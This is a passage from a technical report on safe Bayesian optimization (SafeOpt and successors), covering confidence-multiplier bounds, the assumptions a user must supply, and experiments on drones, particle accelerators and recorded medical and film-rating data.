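A trial at an input with posterior variance σ² yields the information ½ ln(1 + σ²/σₙ²), so a trial where the interval is wide is also an informative one. The information from all trials together cannot exceed γₜ. When these contributions are added up, the squared widths of the intervals at the chosen inputs total at most C₁ βₜ² γₜ. SafeOpt always tries the candidate with the widest interval, and while the safe set stays the same, no new candidates appear and no interval widens. After n trials without growth, the widest interval is therefore no wider than

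√(C₁ βₜ² γₜ / n).

Eventually this is less than ε. Suppose that at this point an uncertified input x′ is still within one step's reach, meaning that some certified x satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x passes the expander test. Its interval is then at most ε wide, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε. This is high enough for x to certify x′, which contradicts the assumption. So either the safe set grows or no uncertified input remains within one step's reach.

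Each time the safe set grows, it gains at least one input, and if the intervals are valid, it never extends beyond R̄₀(S₀). It can therefore grow only a limited number of times, which is why t* contains a count of the reachable inputs.

When the certified set stops growing, the certified input with the highest value is a potential maximizer, because its upper bound is at least as high as any lower bound. Its confidence interval is no wider than ε, so its lower bound is within ε of its value. SafeOpt returns the input with the highest lower bound, and that input's value is at least as high as its lower bound. The value of the returned input is therefore at least f*_ε − ε.

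With a finite grid, t* always exists, but it can be very large. In the example with ε = 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is about 8,500. Even if β stayed at 5.7 and γ at 5, both too low for a long run, t* would be about 1.4 million trials. Measuring each of the 48 reachable inputs until its interval had a width of 0.1 would take only about 6,000 trials with the same multiplier. The bound is this loose because the proof allows a full-length stage for every reachable input, as though each expansion added only one input and earlier measurements didn't help. The proof establishes that the search finishes, but t* is useless for planning how many experiments to run.

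### Why all the intervals must hold at once

An ordinary 95% interval applies to one input at one time, but SafeOpt computes an interval at every input in every round, and the safety proof may rely on any of them. Over 50 rounds on the example's grid of 101 inputs, that makes 5,050 intervals. If each had a 5% chance of missing f, about 250 would miss on average. The misses would tend to cluster, since intervals at neighbouring inputs depend on the same measurements, but a run with no misses would still be far from certain.

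The algorithm certifies inputs as safe when their lower bound is high enough, so an interval that is mistakenly too high is more likely to affect the search than one that is too low. Such a mistake is permanent because the algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound can never fall.

If f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process, there is a simple remedy. Srinivas and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability among all inputs and all rounds, which gives

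βₜ = √(2 ln(|D| π² t² / (6δ))).

With 101 inputs and δ = 0.01, this multiplier is 4.4 in the first round and 5.9 in the fiftieth. It needs no norm bound, but the probability in this result is an average over functions as well as noise, while SafeOpt's guarantee concerns one fixed function.

### Why a Bayesian interval is not enough

A Bayesian credible interval describes what someone who believes the prior should conclude from the data. If the prior correctly describes a large population of systems, 95% credible intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged over that population. For one particular system, that proportion can be anything, including zero. Fiedler and colleagues therefore insist on frequentist intervals, which treat f as fixed and only the data as random.

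Under the example's kernel, the function with the smallest RKHS norm that satisfies f(0.3) = 1 and f(0.38) = −0.96 has a norm of 5. SafeOpt measures this function at the seed, 0.3. With β = 2, it certifies 0.38 as safe from the lower bound at that input whenever the measurement is at least 0.865. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, repeated runs on this same function will certify the unsafe input 91% of the time.

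Under the prior, such a function is extremely unlikely, because its value at 0.38 lies almost five standard deviations below the prediction from the value at 0.3. That probability applies to random draws from the prior and doesn't help an engineer whose machine behaves this way. The norm bound is meant to cover this case. With B = 5, the formula used later in this section gives a multiplier of 8.7, and 0.38 remains uncertified.

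Frequentist and Bayesian guarantees each cover functions that the other does not. Srinivas and colleagues point out that functions drawn from a Gaussian process are rougher than those in its RKHS, and that on a continuous range the drawn functions almost always have infinite RKHS norm. On the example's grid, the norm of a random draw is finite but typically about 10, so assuming B = 2 excludes nearly all the functions that are plausible under the prior.

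### From 470 standard deviations to about five

The formula in the 2015 theorem comes from Srinivas and colleagues, who proved it for any fixed function with a known norm bound:

βₜ = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)).

Suppose the squared norm is at most 1, γ is 5, t is 10 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(10/0.05) is 5.3, its cube is 149, and β is about 470. The theorem holds with a multiplier this large, but the algorithm becomes useless in practice. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 450 after the first trial. Even if β then stopped growing, SafeOpt would have to repeat the trial at 0.3 about 2,500 times before it could certify the neighbouring grid point.

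The constant 300 comes from the way the proof controls the accumulated effect of noise, and has little to do with how uncertain f really is. Srinivas and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants. Several later works improve on the result. One of them, *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), calls the earlier bound "quite loose" and allows the noise variance assumed in the model to differ from the real one.

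Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), in *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, a doctoral thesis, had already proved results from which a far smaller multiplier follows:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) − 2 ln δ).

λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, written σₙ² above, and Kₜ is the table of kernel values among the t inputs tried so far. R describes the real noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This condition allows normal noise, which the 2015 theorem excludes because a normal variable has no upper limit.

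The two terms bound two sources of error. The term B covers the error that exists even without noise, because the posterior mean can differ from f between the measured inputs by up to B standard deviations. The other term limits how far noise can move the mean away from f.

The proof in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows why such a limit can hold everywhere and at all times. The error at x is at most σₜ(x) multiplied by a number that is the same for every x. Bounding that number makes the intervals valid at all inputs at once, so the grid size doesn't appear in the formula.

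To cover all rounds, the proof constructs a quantity from the noise whose expected value never exceeds 1, whatever inputs the algorithm chooses. In the simplest case, with R = λ = 1, it is

Mₜ = exp(Nₜ²/2) / √det(I + Kₜ),

where Nₜ measures the accumulated noise relative to the information in the trials. A quantity of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. As long as it stays below 1/δ, rearranging gives Nₜ² < ln det(I + Kₜ) − 2 ln δ. There is no need to divide δ among the rounds.

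Chowdhury and Gopalan then replace the determinant, which depends on the inputs tried, with the information gain:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With B = R = 1 and the same γ and δ as before, this multiplier is 5.2 instead of 470. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) notes that the change improved regret bounds only by logarithmic factors. It matters more in a safe search, because the width of the interval determines whether the algorithm can leave the seed.

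A smaller multiplier does not always give a narrower interval, because the posterior standard deviation also depends on λ. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets λ slightly above 1. In the running example, this lowers the multiplier to 2.3 but amounts to assuming that the measurements are very noisy. After the first trial, the mean at 0.3 is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the lower bound is about −1.2, which is too low to certify any point as safe. With λ = 0.01, which matches the real noise, the multiplier is larger but the interval is much narrower.

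### Using the trials actually made

The information gain γ is calculated for the best possible choice of trials, which SafeOpt rarely makes because it has to stay close to inputs it has already certified. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, use the determinant instead, because a controller needs its intervals only after the data have arrived and they don't have to allow for trials that nobody made. The user also no longer has to derive a limit on γ for each new kernel.

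The saving is modest in a short run. The four trials in the previous section's example yield information of 6.3, while four evenly spaced trials would yield 9.1. With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 6.7 for the actual trials and would be 7.2 for the evenly spaced ones.

The printed versions of these formulas differ, which matters to anyone implementing them. The 2021 paper omits the division by √λ, which the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues includes. Without it, the intervals are too narrow when λ is below 1. In the example, the 2021 paper's noise term after one trial is 0.3 posterior standard deviations. The posterior standard deviation at the point 0.3 is about the same as the standard deviation of the noise, and normal noise exceeds 0.3 of its standard deviation in magnitude about three times in four.

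That later paper is also inconsistent. Its formula for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound contains 2 ln(det(I + Kₜ/λ)/δ), which counts the logarithm of the determinant twice, while the next line counts it once. The single count is correct because it follows from the square root of the determinant in Mₜ. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also gives the single count. The double count raises the multiplier after one trial from 5.7 to 6.3, so the error makes the method slower but not less safe.

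### What a valid multiplier costs

After the first trial of the running example, the determinant is just 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, and R/√λ is 1. The multiplier is

2 + √(ln 101 − 2 ln 0.01) = 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21) ≈ 5.7.

The table compares its effect with that of the multiplier 2 used in the previous section, and with the formula from the 2015 theorem.

| Multiplier | Lower bound at 0.3 from the model | Certified by the Lipschitz rule | Certified by the input's own lower bound |
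|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 5.7 | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| about 450 | about −44 | only the seed | only the seed |

With the valid multiplier β, the first trial certifies inputs within about 0.04 of the seed by the Lipschitz rule, down from 0.08, and within 0.03 by the inputs' own lower bounds, down from 0.09. The Lipschitz rule now certifies the wider range. A larger β shrinks its range less because it uses the interval at the tried input, where the standard deviation is small, while the other rule uses the interval at the new input, where the standard deviation is larger. So a Lipschitz constant derived from the norm bound speeds up the search when β is large enough for the proof, although it seemed to add nothing when β was 2.

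The valid intervals may still be much wider than necessary. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes the narrowest possible interval for noise with a known limit by solving an optimization problem at each input. In one test with strong noise and measurements on a grid, the average width was 20, compared with 1,090 for an interval based on a Gaussian process. For probabilistic intervals, *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a bound that adapts to the variance of the noise, using an extension of the inequality behind Srinivas and colleagues' proof.

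Theorem 1 does not cover the fixed multipliers of 2 or 3 that most applications use.

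## How has it performed in experiments and on real machines?

Experiments with a fixed confidence multiplier can still show how often a search tries something unsafe and how much it improves performance in a realistic number of trials. Safety violations were rare in the published tests, but a drone crashed because its safety constraint measured the wrong thing, and a proton accelerator shut itself down during a supposedly safe search.

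### Random functions, film ratings and recorded stimulations

In the most controlled experiment of the 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues used functions that matched the model exactly. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid of inputs. For each function, they picked 100 safe seeds at random and ran each algorithm for 100 trials from each seed, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely tried an input below the safety threshold, whereas some of GP-UCB's trials were unsafe. On average, SafeOpt also came closer than SAFE-UCB to the best safely reachable value. GP-UCB found values above that one because it could cross unsafe regions.

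The test functions were drawn from a Gaussian process with the same kernel that the algorithm used, so this experiment tests the algorithm but not the user's ability to choose a kernel. The Lipschitz constant L was estimated from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same process, so a test function's slope could have exceeded it.

Sui and colleagues do not state which multiplier they used in their experiments. They almost certainly did not use the one in their theorem, because a search using it could hardly leave its seed within 100 trials. For functions drawn from the model, they could have justified a much smaller multiplier with the Bayesian formula of Srinivas and colleagues. With 2,500 inputs and δ = 0.05, that multiplier rises from 4.8 in the first trial to 6.4 in the hundredth.

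The other two experiments replayed recorded data. One used MovieLens-100k, a collection of ratings that 943 viewers gave to 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues used the ratings of some of the viewers to compute 20 numbers for each film and 20 for each viewer, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products predicts the rating. When a new viewer arrives, only the films' numbers are known. Assuming a normal distribution for the viewer's numbers makes the viewer's ratings a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and each new rating makes its predictions more certain.

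The safety threshold was the mean of all ratings, so even a slightly below-average film counted as unsafe. The algorithms could recommend only films that the viewer had rated, and they received the recorded rating as the measurement. Within 300 recommendations, GP-UCB went through nearly every reachable film, including many that the viewer disliked. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB made unsafe recommendations "only very rarely", and SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB. All three algorithms soon found a film with the top rating, which is easy on a scale with only five values.

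This kind of replay departs from the theory in two ways. The guarantee applies to the noise-free value of f, but the data contain only noisy ratings, so some of the recommendations counted as unsafe may have been films that the viewer happened to rate harshly. Recommending a film again also returns the same recorded rating, so repetition cannot average out the noise as it would in a live experiment.

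The medical data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the rats' spinal cords through implanted electrodes and measured the activity in their leg muscles. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the positive and negative poles. A configuration counted as safe if the muscle response was above a threshold. GP-UCB soon fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set. Sui and colleagues describe the results as similar to those for the films, but do not say how many of SafeOpt's choices were unsafe.

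SafeOpt did not choose any of the stimuli that the rats received. Sui and colleagues also fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, so the algorithm started with information that a doctor treating a new patient would not have. The result makes a live trial seem reasonable, but it provides little evidence of how safe one would be.

### Separate constraints and changing conditions

In all of these tests a single function measured both quality and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2016 paper extended the algorithm to SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints", in order to tune a robot with separate safety constraints. Each trial returns measurements of the performance f and the constraint functions g₁ to g_q, and each function has its own confidence intervals. The algorithm certifies an input only if it passes the safety test for every constraint, and it looks for potential maximizers using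 the intervals of f alone. An input is an expander if measuring it could help a new input pass the test for at least one constraint. Among the potential maximizers and expanders, SafeOpt-MC tries the input with the widest confidence interval for any of the functions.

That last rule compares quantities in different units, such as metres of tracking error and radians per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function, because otherwise the function with the largest numbers would determine every choice.

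The simplest model is a separate Gaussian process for each function. For the proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues combine all of them into one surrogate function with an extra input i, an index:

F(x, 0) = f(x) and F(x, i) = gᵢ(x) for i = 1, …, q.

(They call this function h, but this report uses h for the safety threshold.) The kernel of F can contain a term that all the functions share, so that a measurement of performance also gives information about safety. Without a shared term, the model is the same as separate Gaussian processes. Since F is a single function, the existing theorem about confidence intervals applies to it directly, and the same form of guarantee covers all the constraints at once.

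Using the indexed function increases the theoretical multiplier, because each trial adds q + 1 measurements to the information gain. Suppose there are 224 constraints and an objective, each with the norm, noise and lengthscale of the running example and no shared term. The norm bound for F is then √225 × 2 = 30, and Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives a multiplier of about 62 after the first trial. Treating the functions separately, each with 1/225 of the failure probability, requires a multiplier of only 7.0, compared with 5.7 for a single function. The indexed function is convenient for proofs, but with many unrelated constraints it gives much wider intervals than separate treatment does.

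SafeOpt-MC can also take account of conditions that affect the system but are not part of the search, such as a robot's battery level or the speed at which it has to fly. Such a condition is called a context, written z. The kernel becomes a product,

k((x, i, z), (x′, i′, z′)) = k₁((x, i), (x′, i′)) · k₂(z, z′),

so a result carries over to a new situation to the extent that both the settings and the contexts are similar. In each round the context is given, and the algorithm chooses x for that context.

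Safety then depends on which contexts occur. If the wind suddenly doubles, there may be no setting that the algorithm can certify for the new conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that every context has at least one certified setting, and suggest that the algorithm stop and ask an expert if one doesn't. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for all contexts together, and the search finds a near-optimal setting for each context that occurs often enough.

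### The drone flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested all of this on the Parrot drone, using the version that certifies inputs by their own lower bounds. They tuned two parameters in every experiment. These were the two gains described earlier for the first controller, and a time constant and a damping ratio for a more sophisticated one. The time constant sets how quickly the drone reacts, and the damping ratio limits overshoot.

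| Flight task | Constraints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m jump, simple controller | Flight score | No unsafe setting in 30 flights |
| 1 m jump, sophisticated controller | Tracking error | Serious crash, experiment stopped |
| 1 m jump, sophisticated controller | Tracking error; angular velocity at most 0.5 rad/s | Search stopped expanding before a violation |
| Circle at 1 m/s | Tracking error at most 0.2 m; angular velocity at most 0.5 rad/s | Only safe settings tried |
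| Circle with speed as context | Same as for the circle at 1 m/s | Safe speed raised to 1.8 m/s |

In the first experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2. The first few flights used gains close to the starting ones until the model had established a small safe region. Later flights moved outward in wide steps, and the last ones tested gains near the best ones in finer steps. The starting gains had produced a poor response to the jump, while the final ones brought the drone to its target quickly and smoothly. The researchers show this improvement as flight paths and do not give a percentage.

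(Anyone who reproduces the experiment should check the sign in the score. As printed, the formula subtracts 95% of the starting gains' negative score, which places those gains just below the threshold of zero. The text requires the threshold to lie below them.)

A single run of 30 safe flights cannot distinguish a very safe method from a fairly safe one. If each flight had an independent 9.5% chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe one time in twenty. This is only a rough guide, because the flights were not independent. A more persuasive point in the method's favor is that an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun with an unstable setting.

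For the sophisticated controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues first measured performance by tracking error alone and set the safety threshold on the same quantity. Fast reactions reduce tracking error, so the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, down from 0.9 at the start. But an aggressive controller also amplifies sensor noise, and the drone crashed. The confidence intervals may have been correct. The algorithm kept the tracking error within its limit, but tracking error did not measure the danger. One function had been enough for both performance and safety in the first experiment because the score also penalised hard manoeuvres.

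The researchers then added a limit on angular velocity, because a drone about to lose control oscillates rapidly around its target. The jump itself requires about 0.4 rad/s, so a limit of 0.5 rad/s left little room. Under this limit, the algorithm stopped lowering the time constant and tested higher damping ratios instead, which allowed slightly faster reactions without the oscillation.

In the circle experiments, the drone lagged behind its moving target and flew too small a circle with the starting settings, but followed the path closely with the tuned ones. The researchers then treated speed as a context, always choosing the highest speed at which at least one setting was safe according to the model. Their kernel over speeds had a lengthscale of 0.25. With the Matérn kernel used in the other experiments, this gives a kernel value of 0.48 between 1 and 1.25 m/s, but only 0.03 between 1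 and 1.8 m/s. Data from the slow circle therefore provided almost no information about the fastest one, and the speed had to rise in stages, each supported by data from earlier flights. Above 1.8 m/s, the tracking error would have exceeded its limit. As the speed rose, the best settings changed from fast reactions to slower ones.

Berkenkamp and colleagues give the multiplier of 2 only for the first experiment and report no trial counts for the others. They say that a constant multiplier roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

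### Particle accelerators

The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, has applied safe Bayesian optimization to much larger machines. One is SwissFEL, a laser that produces extremely short X-ray pulses from fast electrons. Operators have to retune it often, and about a hundred parameters can affect the beam. Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues adjusted 24 of these parameters, the target positions of the beam along part of the machine, in *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL* (2019). SafeOpt's grid becomes impractically large with about five or more parameters, so they ran the safe search along one line at a time through the 24-dimensional space.

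The safety constraint was a lower limit on the energy of the X-ray pulses, which would allow tuning to continue while other scientists are using the beam. Without the constraint, the same method repeatedly fell below the limit, while the safe version did not explore the settings with very low energy. The safe version also found better settings in that comparison, because it wasted no trials on the bad ones.

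The machine allowed one or two trials per second, so a run could include hundreds of trials, far more than on a drone. Another run tuned 40 parameters and reached good values after 800 trials, which took 15 minutes. Kirschner and colleagues do not describe that run as constrained, and they do not state the multiplier for either run.

Safety matters more at the institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator, whose beam carries 1.3 megawatts. Stray protons can damage the machine, so a protection system switches the beam off as soon as any of its monitors exceeds a limit, and restarting takes time. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the total beam losses without triggering a shutdown. They used 224 signals as constraints. If a signal had a warning level below its shutdown limit, they used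 the warning level as the limit.

They used a multiplier of 1, half the value used for the drone. With this multiplier, an input at the edge of the safe set has a 16% chance of being unsafe under the model. To compensate, they added a safety margin of 10% below each limit. One variant of the method also restricted each step to a tenth of the allowed range.

The first tests tuned the strengths of five focusing magnets at about a twentieth of the normal beam current, starting from deliberately poor settings. The constrained versions of the Bayesian method reduced the losses to about 0.1 on the researchers' scale without a shutdown. The unconstrained version caused a shutdown at step 19, and Nelder–Mead, a simple search method popular with accelerator operators, caused one at step 12. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, matched the final result of the constrained versions but exceeded a warning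 level along the way.

The next test used the full beam current and all 16 focusing magnets in that part of the machine. One of the safe variants, which changed one magnet at a time, triggered a shutdown, and the researchers ended its run after 110 steps. CMA-ES also triggered a shutdown, after 50 steps. A variant that followed the estimated direction of steepest improvement completed two runs without interruption.

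Kirschner and colleagues attribute the failure to an earlier configuration of their method, which had no safety margin and used a single constraint, the largest of the 224 signals. The largest signal can switch abruptly from one monitor to another, and the resulting kink violates the smoothness the kernel assumes. They also think noise may have pushed a signal over a limit it was already close to. Either explanation is plausible with a multiplier of 1, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The headline result of up to 16 parameters and 224 constraints needs qualifying, because the model included only one constraint in the 16-parameter runs.

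Restricting the step size made the optimization more cautious and, unexpectedly, faster on this machine. After each change, the accelerator's own control systems need time to stabilize the beam, and they need longer after a large change. A variant without the restriction took about one and a half times as long to finish.

The same researchers returned to SwissFEL with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. They observed no losses during the tuning, so the experiment shows that the method works on another machine but does not test its safety. At both accelerators, an operator could watch plots of the predicted safe region and correct the lengthscale if the region looked too large. At the proton accelerator, an independent system could also stop the beam, so the algorithm was used to avoid expensive interruptions and was not the final safeguard.

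### How common are safe methods?

Stenger and colleagues provide the best overview of how engineers use Bayesian optimization on physical machines. They collected 110 studies published up to 2025 in which each trial ran on real hardware, mainly from leading robotics and control venues. Of these, 57 used the ordinary method without any extension, and 16 used safe exploration. The shares differ greatly between fields, as a count from their lists shows:

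| Field | Studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Industry and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(Three studies appear in two fields each.)

Safe methods are most common in industry, where nearly half the studies use them. Examples include the 2019 work at SwissFEL, precision motion systems and the control of electric motors. Six more of the 16 studies used laboratory equipment such as drones and pendulums. Among them were the tests of GoSafe, a later method that can cross unsafe regions of the parameter space. Most work on walking robots did not use safe exploration, perhaps because a fall in the laboratory is often acceptable.

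One exception is a legged robot that Widmer and colleagues tuned in 2023. According to Stenger and colleagues, this work combined safe exploration with contexts, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done for flying speed. Wischnewski and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune an autonomous racing car in 2019. They reported safety violations and traced them to wrongly chosen Gaussian process settings, a problem since reproduced in simulations. In 2024, Menn and colleagues tuned a car's steering controller with an algorithm that certifies settings as safe using only a Lipschitz constant, so its safety does not depend on a multiplier. The count of 16 omits this study, although Stenger and colleagues discuss it elsewhere as a safe method.

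The great majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, so tuning two on the drone was more typical than tuning 24 at SwissFEL. Stenger and colleagues also conclude that research on methods is well ahead of what engineers use outside the laboratory.

The zero for medicine is the most surprising number in the table, because Sui and colleagues had that field in mind from the start. The 17 medical studies include exosuits that assist walking, artificial knees and ankles, robots for arm training and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. In several of them, a person wore the device while the algorithm adjusted it. These researchers may have been able to limit the device to harmless settings beforehand, leaving nothing unsafe to avoid. The studies of nerve stimulation and of most exoskeletons used ordinary Bayesian optimization.

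The count of zero may leave out trials of safe methods on patients, because Stenger and colleagues concentrated on robotics and control and did not claim to have found everything published elsewhere. Sui and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had used StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then optimizes within it, in clinical experiments with spinal cord stimulation.

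## What must a user know before the guarantee applies?

The safety guarantee depends on information about the system that the user must supply before the first trial. The table lists this information and the effect of an error in each direction.

| What the user must supply | Effect of too much optimism | Effect of too much caution |
|---|---|---|
| A safe seed | The first trial is already unsafe | Good regions stay out of reach |
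| A constraint that measures the harm | The search respects the limit and still does damage | The limit rules out good settings |
| A limit on the noise | Lower bounds rise above the true values | The search needs more trials |
| A function that does not drift | Old certificates remain after they stop being true | The search discards data that are still valid |
| A Lipschitz constant | The search certifies unsafe inputs | The safe set grows in tiny steps |
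| A kernel and its lengthscale | One result certifies too wide an area | One result certifies almost nothing |
| A norm bound | The confidence intervals are too narrow | The safe set stops growing |

Engineers can often check the first few items by ordinary means. The kernel and the norm bound are much harder to check.

### The seed and the constraint

A seed that was safe in earlier runs may not be safe under different conditions. For example, controller gains that keep a drone stable while it hovers may not keep it stable during a one-metre jump.

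SafeOpt keeps treating a seed as safe even after a measurement there falls below the safety threshold. Suppose a user of the running example wrongly lists the input 0.50, where f is −0.04, as a seed. If the first measurement there equals the true value, the model's interval with a multiplier of 2 runs from −0.24 to 0.16. SafeOpt intersects this with the starting interval, which assumed that f is at least 0, and gets 0 to 0.16. The lower bound stays at 0, so the input remains certified.

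Leaving out a safe seed lowers performance but does not endanger the machine. In the example, a second seed at 0.85 would have allowed SafeOpt to reach the higher hill. The seed's value must also be some distance above the threshold. With the valid multiplier of 5.7, the first trial has to return at least 0.68 before the Lipschitz rule certifies a neighbouring grid point as safe.

The constraint has to measure whatever can cause harm. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics this cause usually depends on the machine's states or inputs. Their first constraint on the sophisticated drone controller used tracking error, which did not capture the cause of harm. A user therefore has to list the ways the machine can be damaged and find a measurement for each. The user cannot detect a missing constraint from a run's data before the damage occurs, since every measured quantity may look normal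 until then.

Kim and colleagues note that sometimes nobody knows the safety threshold in advance, and an experimenter learns whether a trial was safe only during or after it. The user then has to choose a limit that is certainly harmless, which may exclude good settings.

### Noise and drift

The user must know an absolute limit on the measurement error for the 2015 theorem, and the noise level R for the later formulas. The user can estimate the noise by measuring repeatedly at the seed, which is assumed to be safe. Stenger and colleagues recommend this for finding a plausible range. A few repetitions give only a rough estimate. If the noise is normal, the estimate from ten measurements will be below 61% of the true standard deviation about one time in twenty.

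Repeated measurements at the seed also don't show how noisy other settings are, and Stenger and colleagues note that noise can vary with the setting. They warn that outliers badly distort a model that assumes normal noise. Some systems return exactly the same value each time a setting is repeated, but a slight change in the setting moves the result up or down irregularly. Repeating the seed on such a system would suggest that there is no noise.

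In the running example, the user assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1. If it were really 0.3, the noise term in Abbasi-Yadkori's formula would triple, and the valid multiplier after one trial would be 13.2 instead of 5.7. Overestimating the noise does less harm. A user who assumes 0.3 when the true value is 0.1 needs four trials at the seed, instead of one, before the Lipschitz rule certifies a neighbour.

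Drift is a change in f during the search. Motors wear out, batteries run down and patients get tired. SafeOpt handles drift poorly because its lower bounds can never fall. After three trials in the example, it has certified 0.42, where f is 0.33. If wear then lowered f by 0.4 everywhere, 0.42 would be unsafe, but SafeOpt would keep it certified whatever the later measurements were.

Such a run may still produce a warning. Valid intervals for a fixed function all contain its true value at a given input, so they must overlap there. If the lower bound at some input exceeds the upper bound, at least one assumption is false, and a careful implementation should stop. Overlap does not prove the assumptions true, because intervals can overlap and still all be wrong.

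If the user can measure the changing condition, such as flying speed, they can include it in the model as a context. For unmeasured changes, Stenger and colleagues describe models that give old data less weight over time, and methods that delete old data. A user who overestimates the drift will lose valid certificates and need more trials to re-establish them.

### The steepest slope

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that an engineer can derive a Lipschitz constant L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Stenger and colleagues also suggest a sensitivity analysis, but say that finding a valid upper limit is "not trivial".

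Estimating L during the search is circular, because the steepest slope may lie in a region that the algorithm has not certified as safe, and measuring it there would require unsafe trials. Safe trials can also underestimate the slope. In the running example, the four trials at 0.08, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.37 suggest a steepest slope of 5.1, while the true figure is about 6.5. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject estimating L from trials when no safety violation is acceptable.

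Controllers pose a particular problem because their behaviour can change very quickly near the edge of stability. Suppose a small error stays constant under one setting but grows exponentially, at a rate of 1 per second, under a slightly different one. After five seconds, the second error is about 148 times as large as the first. Slopes observed among stable settings would greatly underestimate the slope between these two.

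Still, an engineer can at least discuss whether a proposed value of the Lipschitz constant L is reasonable. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) relies on Lipschitz constants for a self-driving car because the usual assumptions are so hard to verify that users replace them with unjustified rules of thumb. SafeOpt's guarantee requires valid confidence intervals as well as a correct L.

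### The kernel and its lengthscale

If the rule certifies an input by its own lower bound, the bound after one trial depends only on the input's distance from the seed divided by the lengthscale, so the certified radius is proportional to the assumed lengthscale, even if that lengthscale is wrong. With a lengthscale of 0.2 and a multiplier of 2, the first trial in the running example certifies everything within 0.092 of the seed. Doubling the assumed lengthscale to 0.4 doubles this radius to 0.184.

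The search would then certify the inputs from 0.12 to 0.48, which all happen to be safe because the unsafe valley begins at 0.49. The two ends are equally uncertain, so the way the program breaks the tie determines which one it tries next and whether the run is safe. If it tries 0.48, it measures a value just above zero and goes no further in that direction. If it tries 0.12, it measures 0.97, and two high values in a row make the function look flat. The model then certifies inputs inside the valley, up to about 0.52, and the third trial is made there and measures about −0.1.

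The prior variance and prior mean are less obvious settings, but they also matter. The prior variance sets how far the function can plausibly differ from the prior mean. Reducing it from 1 to 0.25 in the example widens the certified radius from 0.09 to 0.16. Setting the prior mean too high can do even more harm. If a user set it to 2.5 with a threshold of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a multiplier of 2, every input would have a lower bound of 0.5 before any data arrived, and the search would classify the whole range as safe.

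In ordinary Bayesian optimization, users often let the program choose the values of settings such as the lengthscale and noise level that best explain the data so far. Stenger and colleagues warn that these values can contradict what engineers know, for example by implying an extremely small noise level. In a safe search, the early data also come from a small area around the seed, where even a rugged function can look smooth. Many studies of safe methods therefore fix the settings beforehand, mostly using short lengthscales and a Matérn kernel that allows fairly rough functions. Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to find suitable values for a truly unknown function.

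These precautions did not prevent the violations on Wischnewski and colleagues' racing car. In their review, Stenger and colleagues report that the study used the rough Matérn kernel, short lengthscales and fixed settings, but do not identify which setting was wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues simulated such errors by generating functions from a Matérn kernel and giving SafeOpt a lengthscale four times too long, with a multiplier calculated from a proven formula. Their paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower failure rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

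The search performed worse with a lengthscale one fifth of the correct value than with one that was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no visible difference to performance when the lengthscale was correct. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale mattered more than the type of kernel, at least in their tests.

### Why a good approximation is not enough

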